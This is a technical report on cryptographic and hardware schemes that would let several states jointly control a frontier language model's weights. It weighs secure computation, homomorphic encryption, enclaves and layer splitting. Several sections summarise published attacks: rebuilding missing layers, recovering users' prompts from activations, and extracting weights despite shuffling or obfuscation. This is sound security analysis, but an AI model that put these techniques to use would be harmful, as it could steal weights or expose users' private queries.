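Developers can shorten a training run by adding chips, but they could hardly add enough to offset a thousandfold slowdown. To finish in 90 days, a project that would otherwise use 100,000 GPUs would need 100 million. At 1,200 watts each, they would draw 120 gigawatts, more than the electricity demand of most countries.

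Storage and communication would also be a problem. Each extra token in the LLaMA-7B runs required about 1.4 GB of one-time keys. For two trillion training tokens, the forward passes alone would use up 2.7 trillion GB of keys. A dealer would have to create and deliver all of them, though they need not all exist at once.

A protocol based on Beaver triples avoids those keys but requires each custodian to send 8 TB of masked weights per training step, which takes 640 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. Over 100,000 steps, these transfers would take two years. Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but batches beyond a certain size waste computation.

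The members could instead train the model in enclaves, which slow training far less, and have an enclave split the finished weights into shares for MPC. The weights would then be exposed only to someone who broke into an enclave during training.

### How much would have to change

One token per second is slow for a chat service but fast enough for many official uses. Running a 405-billion-parameter model at that speed would require SIGMA to be 384 times as fast, PUMA about 9,400 times, BumbleBee about 47,000 times, and NEXUS about 83,000 times for a single query. FuseFSS's best result on a LLaMA model was a 22% speedup. SIGMA would need 30 successive improvements of that size to reach one token per second, and the problem of the dealer's keys would still have to be solved.

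Specialized chips could speed up HE more. Even if the proposed WHET accelerator made every part of NEXUS's computation faster by the full 15.3 times claimed for it, a single query to a 405-billion-parameter model would still take 1.5 hours per token. GPUs newer than NEXUS's A100s would reduce this time further, but hiding the weights from the host would increase it.

Intercontinental MPC would also have to use far fewer rounds. With a round-trip time of 250 milliseconds, generating one token per second allows at most four rounds per token, but a 100-layer model needs an estimated 9,300. Gradual improvements to existing protocols are unlikely to cut the number of rounds by a factor of more than 2,000. The members would have to move almost the whole computation to HE, design a model with very few nonlinear steps, or accept having the custodians' machines close together.

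Suppose the members would accept a training run twice as long as normal. Starting from a thousandfold overhead, they would need a 500-fold improvement in computation and enough bandwidth to support it. Starting from EncFormer's ratio, they would need a 15,000-fold improvement.

Cryptographic joint control will likely become practical much sooner for small models and short answers. SIGMA's 38 seconds for a pass through a 13-billion-parameter model would be tolerable for a yes-or-no answer, which takes a single pass. Six distant custodians would wait longer, because at the same 93 rounds per layer, a 40-layer model would need 3,720 rounds, or about 16 minutes with round trips of 250 milliseconds. A government could wait that long for an important yes-or-no answer, but not for each word of a report.

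## Splitting a model's layers among custodians

Model splitting gives each custodian a different block of the model's layers in readable form, so nobody holds the whole model and every pass must go through each custodian's machine in turn. Martic and colleagues at DeepMind proposed it in 2018 because they considered multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption too slow for training large neural networks. Splitting adds little computation but offers no cryptographic guarantee. Its security depends on how hard it is to replace a missing block, and for current language models that may be fairly easy.

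If the nine states' model has 100 layers, each custodian holds about 11 of them, or 111 GB, which fits in the memory of a single B200. As with MPC, the custodians need machines that the host can't reach.

### How a pass travels

Martic and colleagues describe a training step for two parties. Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest.

1. Alice runs a batch of training data through her layer.
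2. She sends Bob the resulting activations, which are the numbers that the next layer takes as its input.
3. Bob runs them through his layers, compares the output with the correct answers, and works backward to find how each of his weights should change.
4. He sends Alice gradients, which tell her how a small change in each activation would affect the error.
5. Alice uses the gradients to correct her own weights.

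During training with nine custodians, activations pass from the first to the ninth and gradients pass back. Inference needs only the forward pass, after which the ninth custodian sends the chosen token to the first to start the next pass. Engineers already split large models across GPUs this way, a technique called pipeline parallelism. Because the whole model never exists in one place, even during training, the custodians don't have to trust anyone to encrypt the finished weights and delete the original.

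Every pass through the model needs every custodian, which meets Martic and colleagues' strict standard of consent. But the custodians have less control over further training, because the ninth can use the activations it receives during ordinary inference to retrain its own 11 layers without gradients from anyone else. Any custodian can also alter its own block without telling the others. Model splitting has no equivalent of SPDZ's authentication codes, so the others would have to send test questions with known answers, and would detect the alteration only if it changed those answers.

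### Traffic and delay

The amount of data depends on the model's width, the number of values that represent each token between layers. Assume a width of 16,384 and two bytes per value. Each token then sends

16,384 × 2 = 32,768 bytes, or 32 KB,

across each boundary between custodians. A training batch of four million tokens sends about 131 GB of activations across each boundary and the same amount of gradients back. For comparison, each custodian would have to send 8 TB of masked weights per training step under MPC.

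Larger batches don't reduce the total traffic, because it grows with the number of tokens. To train on 10 trillion tokens in 90 days, the custodians would have to finish a batch every 3.1 seconds, which takes about 340 gigabits per second in each direction. Links of that capacity between nine countries would be expensive, but governments could afford them. Compression would reduce the capacity needed. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, cite a lossless method for compressing activations and gradients that a public training run over the internet has used. They work for Pluralis, a company that develops this kind of training, so they have an interest in calling the method well established.

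For inference, the delay matters more than the amount of data. Each new token needs eight hops between custodians and a ninth back to the start. If a hop takes 40 milliseconds on average, the hops add

9 × 0.04 = 0.36 seconds per token.

A 500-word answer of about 750 tokens would take four and a half minutes plus computing time, compared with a month in the optimistic estimate for MPC. The custodians can work on other users' tokens in the meantime, so the delay doesn't limit total output. Long and colleagues report that Petals, an earlier system that splits models among volunteers' computers, reached six tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model.

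### Model completion and its hardness

Suppose eight custodians collude, or one of them steals the other seven blocks it needs. They have eight ninths of a trained model and probably the training data too. Martic and colleagues call the task of restoring the original performance from such a partial model *model completion*. They measure its hardness as the expected cost of retraining by the fastest available procedure, divided by what the original training cost to reach the same performance:

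hardness(α) = least expected retraining cost to reach level α ÷ original cost to reach level α.

The level α is the fraction of the original improvement the attacker wants to recover. If an untrained image classifier gets 100% of images wrong and the trained one gets 40% wrong, then α = 1 means an error rate of 40%, and α = 0.9 means 46%. If the original training took 50,000 steps to reach 46% and the attacker needs 10,000, the hardness at that level is 0.2. Hardness can't exceed 1, because the attacker could always discard the stolen layers and train from scratch.

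Hardness doesn't have to rise with α, because each level has its own denominator. In one of the paper's experiments, hardness was 0.5 for recovering 90% of the improvement and about 0.4 for recovering all of it. Full recovery took more steps, but the original training had also needed many more steps to get that far.

### The 2018 experiments

The researchers trained a network, replaced the weights in one layer or a small group of layers with random ones, and measured how long retraining took. They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on ImageNet photographs. They also tested three agents that learn by trial and error: A3C and Rainbow, which play Atari games, and IMPALA, which acts in the 3D worlds of DeepMind Lab.

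They tried four ways an attacker could retrain the model: retrain all the weights together, freeze the stolen weights and train only the missing ones, replace the missing layer with a larger one, or start the missing weights from a different random distribution. Retraining everything usually worked best. Freezing the stolen weights never restored the full performance of either image classifier. The researchers tried the other two only on A3C, where larger layers did worse and different random distributions made no significant difference.

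The table gives the median cost of full recovery by the fastest procedure, with a range across the layers they removed.

| Model | Share of the original training cost |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39 to 44% |
| ResNet50 | 34 to 36% |
| A3C | 11 to 66% |
| Rainbow, stored experience lost | 70 to 71% |
| Rainbow, stored experience kept | 39 to 52% |
| IMPALA | 39 to 51% |

The size of the missing layer mattered surprisingly little, while its type and place in the network mattered more. Replacing A3C's first layer, which has 8,192 weights (less than 1% of the total), took 66% as much training as the original model, while replacing a layer with 93% of the weights took 33%. Martic and colleagues also compared versions of AlexNet with about 7 million and 55 million weights and found no significant difference.

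The agents were mostly harder to complete than the classifiers because an agent with a missing layer plays badly and has to rediscover useful moves. Rainbow was much easier to complete when the attacker kept the trained agent's stored experience. Colluding custodians who had kept records of the model's training would have a similar advantage.

Partial recovery often took far less training. ResNet50 regained 90% of its improvement with 2 to 15% of the training originally needed to reach that level. It is a residual network, in which each group of layers adds its result to the numbers passing through instead of replacing them. When one group is missing, much of the information still gets past it. Even AlexNet, which isn't residual, regained 80% of its improvement with 8 to 22% of the training originally needed to reach that level.

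### Why 40% is a ceiling

The paper reports that full recovery takes about 40% of the effort of the original training in many settings. This is an upper bound on the difficulty, because the researchers tried only a few procedures and thought that much faster ones probably existed.

The paper's appendix also suggests that the 40% for the image classifiers partly reflects the training schedule. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction, at fixed points during training, and performance often jumps soon afterwards. During retraining, AlexNet's learning rate dropped at step 45,000 of 120,000 (38% of the way through), and ResNet50's dropped at step 20,000 of 60,000 (33%). Both models recovered fully just after these drops, whichever layer was missing. An attacker who reduced the learning rate earlier might have finished earlier.

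Random weights are also a poor starting point. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, studied how to continue training a language model after the machines that hold one block of layers fail. In a model with 500 million parameters, replacing the lost block with a copy of a neighboring one worked significantly better than using random weights, and averaging the two neighbors worked better still. An attacker can fill in a missing block the same way with almost no effort.

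### Missing layers in language models

Transformers also have residual connections, so the ResNet50 results are probably more relevant. Most recent evidence comes from pruning, in which researchers delete layers to make a model faster. They often measure the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

Some layers are nearly dispensable. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that removing one well-chosen layer of 36 raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, from 23.5 to 24.2, and removing three raised it to 26.8. Training a small add-on for only 200 steps reversed 60% of the damage from losing one layer and 48% from losing three.

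A simple substitute can also stand in for several layers. *ReplaceMe* (2025) replaces blocks of Llama 2 7B with a single linear map, which is one matrix multiplication. Average accuracy on six tests fell from 67.5% to 61.3%, then rose to 64.7% after fine-tuning. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested about 53,000 pruned models and found that after this kind of repair, the layers that do the least harm when removed are next to each other. This is a problem for model splitting, because a custodian's block also consists of neighboring layers.

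However, these researchers choose which layers to remove, whereas an attacker has to replace whichever block is missing. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a single layer from SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, could slightly improve perplexity or increase it by as much as 63,419%, depending on the layer. Perplexity can also fail to reflect the loss of particular skills. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing even one layer from models with seven or eight billion parameters can sharply reduce their scores in mathematics and programming.

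Pruning also leaves the gap empty or nearly so, while an attacker can fill it with new layers and train them. In a study closer to that situation, Blagoev and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in six blocks of four layers and simulated repeated failures, with a 16% chance per hour that a block would be lost. They rebuilt each lost block from its neighbors and kept training. After 30,000 steps, the model's perplexity was between 17.1 and 17.6, compared with 16.1 for a model that lost no blocks.

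A small transformer can lose a sixth of its layers several times during training and end up only slightly worse. The first and last blocks were harder to replace because they have only one neighbor, and the replacement method failed when two adjacent blocks were lost together. Because the model was still in training, the experiment doesn't show how quickly an attacker could repair a finished one.

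### What eight ninths of the model are worth

No experiment in this literature removes a ninth of a frontier model and retrains it, so the retraining time has to be estimated. If the original run took 90 days on all nine custodians' machines, a hardness of 40% means retraining would take 36 days on the same machines, about 40 days on the eight colluders' own, or 324 days for a single state with a ninth of the machines. At a hardness of 10%, the eight would need 10 days and the single state 81. A hardness of 10% seems more realistic for a model nearly as good as the original, because ResNet50 recovered most of its performance with little retraining.

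Colluders may have a much easier way to replace the missing block. The custodians on either side of it see all its inputs and outputs, so they can record both and train a replacement to imitate the block directly. Martic and colleagues mention that an attacker may have access to earlier activations, but they didn't test this.

The recordings take up 64 KB per token, so 10 billion tokens need about 655 TB. A service that answers a million questions a day with 750 tokens each would produce that many in two weeks, and the training run would produce a thousand times more. The replacement has only a ninth of the model's layers, so each training token costs about a ninth of the usual arithmetic. Even 100 passes over the recordings would cost

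(100 × 10 billion ÷ 10 trillion) × 1/9 = 1.1%

of the original run, or about a day on the project's machines. Whether 10 billion tokens would be enough is unknown, and the copy might fail on unusual inputs. But the members shouldn't rely on a missing ninth to stop eight states, or one state that has stolen their blocks.

Members could make the attack harder by testing how well the model works without each block and moving the boundaries until no block is easy to replace. Martic and colleagues also suggest designing networks to make completion hard. The choice of boundaries matters most at the end of the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes recovering the complete final layer of commercial models using only queries. A custodian that held only that layer would have almost no power to stop the others from using the model.

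### What the activations reveal

Das and colleagues write that splitting and shuffling schemes without cryptography "have suffered severe attacks". Attackers reconstructed the user's text or the model's weights from the activations the parties exchanged.

The first custodian in the chain can read the user's question, and the last can read the answer. Custodians in the middle see only activations, but these contain nearly all the information in the text. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover the text from them. The attacker starts with random inputs, runs them through the model's earlier layers, and adjusts them until the result matches the intercepted activations. The attacker then picks the token nearest to each adjusted input. On Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters, this recovered more than 98% of the words in users' prompts.

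The attack requires knowing the earlier layers, which a lone custodian in the middle of the chain doesn't. It would need a stolen copy of the earlier blocks or help from the first custodian, which could simply share the text. Activations from late in the model are no safer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that an attacker who knew the model recovered the exact input from the last layer's activations in 73% of cases. Users who want to keep their questions secret would therefore have to trust at least the first and last custodians, whereas MPC can hide questions from all of them.

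Recovering a custodian's weights is harder when its block contains more layers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, solved for individual weight matrices from their inputs and outputs, even though the system shuffled the activations before revealing them. They sent nearly identical queries, matched up the shuffled values, and recovered close copies of the weights of two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, for about one dollar in queries. But their attacker saw activations inside each layer. A custodian's neighbors see only what enters and leaves its block of 11 layers, with many nonlinear steps in between, so they would have to train an imitation of the block instead of simply solving equations for its weights.

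### Blocks stolen at different times

A thief can steal the nine blocks at different times. If the weights stay the same for a year, a block stolen in January will still work with one stolen in December, and the project can't take either back.

Long and colleagues propose scrambling the blocks regularly so that old and new ones don't fit together. In a toy model, one block multiplies its input by 4 and the next multiplies by 5, so the model multiplies by 20. The custodians double the first number and halve the second, which gives 8 and 2.5. The model still multiplies by 20, but a thief with the old first block and the new second block gets 4 × 2.5 = 10. In the real scheme, custodians of neighboring blocks use a large random matrix and its inverse instead of doubling and halving, then delete both matrices.

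Scrambling Llama 3.2 1B every 30 seconds added about 3% to the delay and 10% to GPU memory use. Combining layers taken at different times gave a useless model, and retraining it took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch to the same level. An attacker who had activations for the same input from before and after a change in the scrambling could work out what had changed. In the toy model, a known input of 1 gives 4 before and 8 after, which reveals the doubling. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent, though a custodian that can submit its own questions might find it easier than an outsider would. They tested the scheme only in simulations on single machines.

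Scrambling helps against spies, who collect blocks slowly, but not against eight custodians who pool their current blocks, because those blocks are designed to fit together. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest. Placing each block in an enclave would make pooling harder, but custodians would again have to trust the hardware.

### From 9 of 9 to 6 of 9

Splitting the layers gives every custodian a veto. All nine must take part, so the model stops if one refuses, loses its connection or has a fire. To let the model run without some of the custodians, the group has to give copies of the same block to more than one custodian, and each copy leaves colluding custodians with less of the model to reconstruct.

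If each custodian also holds the next custodian's block, with the ninth holding the first, any one of them can drop out. But custodians 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 together hold all nine blocks, so those five states could run the model without the consent of the other four. Keeping the duplicates ready to take over immediately also takes more computing time. In Blagoev and colleagues' tests, a training step took 151 seconds instead of 91 when each machine also computed the next block's forward pass.

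An exact 6-of-9 rule needs the same arrangement as Shamir's padlocks, with parts of the model in place of the locks. The model is split into 126 parts, and each custodian holds 56 of them. Each part is missing from one group of five custodians and held by the other four. The table shows how much of the model the best-placed group of colluders of each size would still lack.

| Colluding custodians | One copy of each block | Each block also held by a neighbor | 126 parts, four copies each |
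|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 78% | 56% |
| 2 | 78% | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 12% |
| 4 | 56% | 11% | 4% |
| 5 | 44% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Under the exact rule, five colluders lack 0.8% of the model, which is less than one layer of a 100-layer model. Removing one of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers did little harm to its perplexity, so the five could perhaps ignore the gap or fill it with a little training. Parts this small may also contain only a few weight matrices, which would make it more feasible to solve for the weights from activations. With Shamir's scheme, by contrast, five shares reveal nothing about the weights.

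The members would do better to keep one working copy of each block and store encrypted backups under a 6-of-9 key. If a custodian refused or lost its block, six others could unlock the backup and give it to another member. At the start, five colluding members would still lack 44% of the model. But each replacement would give some member an extra readable block, and if the original custodian returned, nobody could ensure that the member erased its copy.

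## Who must be trusted under each approach, and how they combine

All four designs require some trust. With threshold key release, the members must trust the chip makers and rely on the host being unable to break an enclave. With MPC and HE, they must mainly trust the custodians. Layer splitting relies on missing blocks being hard to replace.

The table assumes a good version of each design. Under key release, the custodians send partial decryptions to enclaves in the host state. Under MPC, six custodians compute in their own countries and use authentication codes. Under HE, the host computes on encrypted weights while the custodians hold the key shares. In the split model, each of the nine states holds one readable block.

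| Adversary | Key release to enclaves | MPC | HE with a shared key | Layer splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Gets the whole model if it breaks one enclave | Holds one share, which reveals nothing | Holds encrypted weights, but one false ciphertext could reveal the key | Holds one ninth of the model |
| Chip maker and its government | Can forge an attestation and obtain the key | Must extract weight shares from six states | Must extract key shares from six states | Must extract blocks from up to nine states |
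| Five colluding custodians | Learn nothing from their key shares | Learn nothing | Learn nothing unless a sixth answers a false ciphertext | Hold 56% of the model |
| Six colluding custodians | Recover the model if they have the encrypted file | Recover the model | Recover the model if they have the encrypted weights | Hold 67% of the model |
| Software flaw | Can expose the whole model | Exposes one share, or all if everyone runs the same program | Can expose the key if it is in the custodians' software | Exposes one block, or all if everyone runs the same program |
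| One custodian who refuses | Can't stop the other eight | Interrupts the run until another state replaces it | Delays an answer | Stops the model until six states unlock a backup |

### Hosts, chip makers and software

Key release puts readable weights on the host's servers, so a host that defeats one enclave, for example with an interposer, gets all the weights. Under MPC, defeating its own machine doesn't give the host the weights, because it holds only one share and can't reach the machines that hold the others. HE leaves the machines with the host but keeps the other key shares abroad, so opening a server gains the host nothing. The host's best chance is to get the custodians to accept a false ciphertext, so they have to check its computation. In a split model, the host has about 11 of 100 layers and would have to train the rest, which would save it little compared with training its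 own model.

The maker of an enclave can certify a false key, and if the maker colludes with the host, the custodians will send their contributions to an ordinary computer. The other designs don't rely on attestations, but the custodians still compute on chips that someone else made. Under MPC, a maker with a hidden way into its chips would have to get 8 TB of shares out of each of six government sites unnoticed. For a split model, it would need 111 GB from each of nine sites, or from slightly fewer sites if it could retrain the missing blocks. HE is the safest here because a key share is only about 8 MB, and a custodian could process it on a simple computer from any maker it trusts. However, checking the host's work requires powerful chips, and a tampered chip could approve a false ciphertext.

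Five dishonest custodians learn nothing from their shares under key release or MPC. If the host is one of them, it can still attack the enclave, but it could do that alone. Under HE, the five can rebuild the key if any of the four honest custodians answers a false ciphertext, because they can use the reply and their own shares to calculate that custodian's share. If the model is split, the five hold more than half the layers in readable form and can try to train replacements for the rest.

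A bug in the enclave's virtual machine, driver or inference program can expose the whole model, because all the weights are readable in one place. Under MPC, a bug on one custodian's machines exposes one share, and in a split model it exposes one block. But if every custodian installs the same program, a thief can use the same bug against all of them. Independently written versions would reduce this risk, but they would be expensive. Under HE, a bug in the host's software usually produces only wrong answers. The dangerous bugs are in the custodians' much smaller decryption software, such as one that makes it add too little noise.

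If one state refuses to cooperate, this has little effect under key release or HE, because any six of the other eight can respond. Under MPC, a state in the active group can interrupt a run until another replaces it. In a split model, one state's refusal stops everything until six states unlock an encrypted backup of its block and give the block to another state.

### What six custodians can do in private

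Six custodian states can recover the weights without using the machines that run the model. Under key release, five of them send the sixth their 32-byte shares, 160 bytes in all, and the sixth decrypts its copy of the file. Under HE, the five shares total about 40 MB, and the six also need the encrypted weights, which they can get from the host or from any custodian that keeps a copy to check the host's work. Under MPC, they must move 40 TB of weight shares to one place, which takes about nine hours at 10 gigabits per second. No attestation or log records any of this, so the other three states may not notice.

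When a model is split among nine states, six of them still lack three blocks, but only because ordinary use requires all nine. If the project keeps backups under a 6-of-9 key, the six can decrypt the backups of the missing blocks too.

Cryptography can therefore remove the need to trust enclave hardware, but not the need to trust the quorum. The six shares needed to run the model under agreed rules after a public vote are also enough to copy it in secret. Raising the threshold means that more states must conspire to copy the model, but it also lets fewer states block the project. With a threshold of *k* out of nine, 10 − *k* states can block it, so a threshold of eight would require eight conspirators but let any two states stop the model.

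The conspirators can also hide who they are. Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* that a quorum can build a decryption key that nobody can trace to its members. In common schemes, the quorum can also calculate everyone else's share. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the holders of shares 1 and 3 can find the line 42 + 15*x* and so know that holder 2 has 72. Six states could likewise calculate the other three states' shares, leak them and frame their owners.

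Boneh and colleagues' remedy would be of limited use here. Their key shares leave hidden evidence in any decryption program built from them. An investigator who obtains the program can feed it specially prepared ciphertexts and identify at least one of its makers from the outputs. *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Zhandry, 2026) describes a version that can identify *t* traitors, with ciphertexts whose size grows with *t*². For six custodians this growth is modest, especially as the project wraps only one short key per file.

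But tracing works only when there is a program to examine. It could deter custodians from selling a key to an outsider. Six states that want the model for themselves, however, would decrypt it once and keep the weights, leaving no program to examine. Boneh and colleagues acknowledge that traitors can also offer decryption as a service and shut it down when they receive a suspicious ciphertext.

Other cryptographers try to make conspirators afraid of one another. Mielniczuk (2024) describes "secret sharing with snitching", in which every illegal reconstruction produces proof that it happened. The scheme assumes that some tasks are easy for one machine but infeasible to split among machines whose operators distrust one another. A notice from the cryptologists' association, IACR (2025), adds that the guarantee holds only if no large coalition of mutually trusting parties exists. Five of Forethought's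 nine founders already share intelligence, so they may not meet this condition. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) study protocols in which a conspirator can publish a cryptographic proof against the others. Such schemes could deter states that expect a partner to inform on them, but they can't recover a stolen model, and a fine would hardly deter a government that wants the model.

### Shares that custodians can't export

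Pooling shares becomes harder if the custodians can't read them. Each custodian could keep its share in a tamper-responsive module that never outputs it. The module would check the enclave's attestation against the signed manifest and send a partial decryption only to that enclave. It could also require receipts from seven states before responding, so that at least one state outside the six would know about the release. However, any three states could then block a release by withholding their receipts.

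Zama, a homomorphic encryption company, uses non-exportable shares in its key service. Different organizations operate the service's 13 nodes, and each node runs inside an AWS Nitro enclave that is meant to prevent the operator from reading its own share. The protocol tolerates malicious behavior by at most a third of the nodes. Amazon's key service stores the encrypted key material and releases it only to enclaves running approved software. Zama says that Amazon would have to collude with the operators to break the system. Relying on Amazon in this way may be acceptable for a blockchain, but nine states worried about the United States shouldn't keep all their shares in one American company's enclaves.

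The custodians would again have to trust hardware, and the likely attacker is now a custodian, which keeps its module in its own building for years. Still, a module is much easier to protect than a GPU server. A module stores 32 bytes and does little more than one multiplication per file, so it fits in the sealed casing of a hardware security module. Conspirators would have to open six modules. To guard against a dishonest maker, no more than five states should use the same maker's modules.

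Non-exportable shares help less with the other cryptographic designs. Under HE, six conspirators could pass off the encrypted weights as answers and submit them to the modules for decryption. A limit on requests wouldn't stop them, because this takes only about as many requests as 10,000 ordinary 500-word answers. Under MPC, each share is 8 TB and in constant use, so the module would have to be a whole server, which its custodian could attack with an interposer.

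### Combining the designs

The custodians could run MPC inside enclaves from different makers in different countries. Breaking one enclave would then yield only one share, and a flaw in one maker's chips would expose only the shares on those chips. Six conspirators would each have to attack their own server before they could pool their shares. But the choice of makers is narrow, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. The enclaves would also slow MPC, which already takes about an hour per token, so the combination makes more sense for keys than for a large model.

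A more practical arrangement uses cryptography only for keys and votes. The states generate the wrapping key jointly, keep their shares in modules, and release each data key to an enclave that runs the model. The cryptography handles only a few bytes per file, so the model runs at the enclave's normal speed. The patent by Rademacher and colleagues divides the work this way between two parties. In one version, the enclave's image contains no networking software except the secure component (it omits even the usual remote login server), and the software allows only listed operations. The nine states should adopt both restrictions, but the host could still physically attack the enclave, where the weights are readable.

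Putting each custodian's layers in an enclave in its own country reduces that danger. A host that broke its own enclave would get only a ninth of the model. The enclaves can encrypt activations before passing them on, so custodians can't record them to train replacements for missing blocks. Six conspirators would have to break six enclaves and would still lack a third of the layers. However, if they could read their shares of a key that opens all the blocks, they could bypass the enclaves, so this design needs the modules too. It still depends on the chip makers, who could expose every block by forging attestations.

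### Protecting only a small part

Members could save effort by protecting only a small part of the model and leaving the rest, which should be useless on its own, on ordinary hardware. In *OML*, Cheng (2025) calls the protected part "critical compute". The owner keeps this part and publishes the rest. Cheng suggests that several parties could run the critical part by multiparty computation (MPC) if it were small enough. For example, six custodians might run a thousandth of the model under MPC while the host ran the rest at full speed.

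Cheng considers three protections, none of which offers an absolute guarantee. Software obfuscation only makes reverse engineering harder, enclaves require trust in their makers, and homomorphic encryption has an overhead of around 1,000 times. An attacker who has the public part and can ask unlimited authorized questions can reconstruct what the model does from its answers, so Cheng recommends limiting the number of answers. Custodians should consider such a limit under every design, because anyone can train an imitation on a model's answers.

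It is hard to find a small component that the rest of the model can't work without. If the component is a block of layers, an attacker can retrain it. Many proposals instead keep the nonlinear steps, which take little compute, in an enclave. An ordinary GPU multiplies the data by disguised weights, and the enclave then corrects the result. Adding a fresh random number to every weight would be a strong disguise, but to correct the result, the enclave would have to multiply the data by all those random numbers, which is as much work as the original multiplication. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that practical schemes therefore use disguises with a simpler structure.

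Seven published schemes rely on four operations: shuffling the columns of a weight matrix, scaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a low-rank matrix, whose columns are all combinations of a few vectors. These operations leave much of each column's direction visible. For example, scaling the column (3, 4) to (6, 8) doesn't change its direction. An attacker can therefore match the altered columns with those of the public model the developer started from.

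Zhou and colleagues' attack produced close substitutes for models under these protections, including three schemes published in 2025 (ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO). It uses several differently disguised copies of the weights and a small amount of training data. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. A model that the nine states trained from scratch would have no public starting point, which should make this attack much harder. The researchers also propose disguises that mix columns, but they tested these only against their own attack and don't claim that they are secure in general.

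*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that needs no public model. It targets schemes in which the enclave adds noise to the data it sends to the GPU. To save time, the enclave prepares a few secret noise vectors at startup and combines them to make all later noise. Suppose the noise is always a multiple of (1, 2) and the hidden numbers are (5, 3). The GPU might receive (9, 11) or (15, 23), but twice the first number minus the second is always 7, just as it is for (5, 3). An attacker who finds such combinations can learn about the hidden numbers despite the noise.

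Saini and colleagues used this weakness to recover the secret shuffling of a layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, which also reveals the layer's weights. They report the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters.

Shuffling also fails in some MPC systems. To avoid slow nonlinear protocols, these systems show one party the activations in shuffled order and let it compute the nonlinear steps without encryption, which makes inference tens of times faster. Li and colleagues recovered weights for about a dollar in queries by matching activations between runs. This avoids guessing the order, which the systems' designers had argued was impossible because even 100 values have about 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders. The matching works because random rounding errors in the protocol change the activations only slightly from run to run. If one run gives 0.31, 0.90 and 0.52 and the next gives 0.91,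 0.53 and 0.30, pairing the nearest values lines them up. The recovered weights are in an unknown order, but they compute the same results.

Using a fresh mask for each batch is practical if only the data needs hiding. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) mixes the tokens of each batch with a new random matrix before sending them to an ordinary GPU. This added 20 to 30% to the computation in a small benchmark on Llama 2 7B. But the GPU can read the weights, so the method protects users' questions and not the model.

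The host could observe a partly protected model for months, while the published attacks take minutes or cost a dollar. Das and colleagues advise developers who must keep weights private to avoid split or statistical schemes that reveal them. The nine states should also avoid such schemes unless one comes with a convincing security proof.

### Which design for which stage

The members can use the strongest cryptography for storage, because a stored model does no computing. Giving every state a Shamir share of the weights takes no more space than giving every state an encrypted copy, and the weights stay secret even if somebody breaks the cipher. Encrypted copies are more convenient, because the members need only six key shares and one surviving copy to recover the model. For a long-term archive, they should split the data key directly instead of wrapping it with elliptic-curve encryption,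 which a large quantum computer could break.

Training needs enclaves, because cryptography would slow a run a thousandfold and make it last for centuries. The weights are readable inside the host's servers for months, so guards, inspections and tamper-responsive enclosures are especially important during training. Splitting the layers among nine countries would prevent the host from holding the whole model, but each country would need a large data center and very fast links to its neighbors.

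MPC and HE suit small models that answer rare, important questions in a word or two, where a wait of several minutes is tolerable. With either method, the custodians don't have to trust an enclave. Das and colleagues favor HE or hybrids with few rounds when the parties are far apart, because every round of MPC has to wait for the network. MPC is the better choice if the custodians' machines are close together, or if nobody wants to repeat the host's computation to check it.

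For a trillion-parameter model with many users, only enclaves and layer splitting are fast enough. Enclaves in one data center, with threshold key release and expiring permits, reduce throughput by about 3%. They suit members who expect the host to accept inspections and who could tolerate the theft of the model. Members who fear a seizure should place the layers in separate enclaves in their own countries. Each user would then get fewer than three tokens per second, and the service would stop whenever one state withdrew. The project could also serve older models from the host's data center and split only the newest one across countries.
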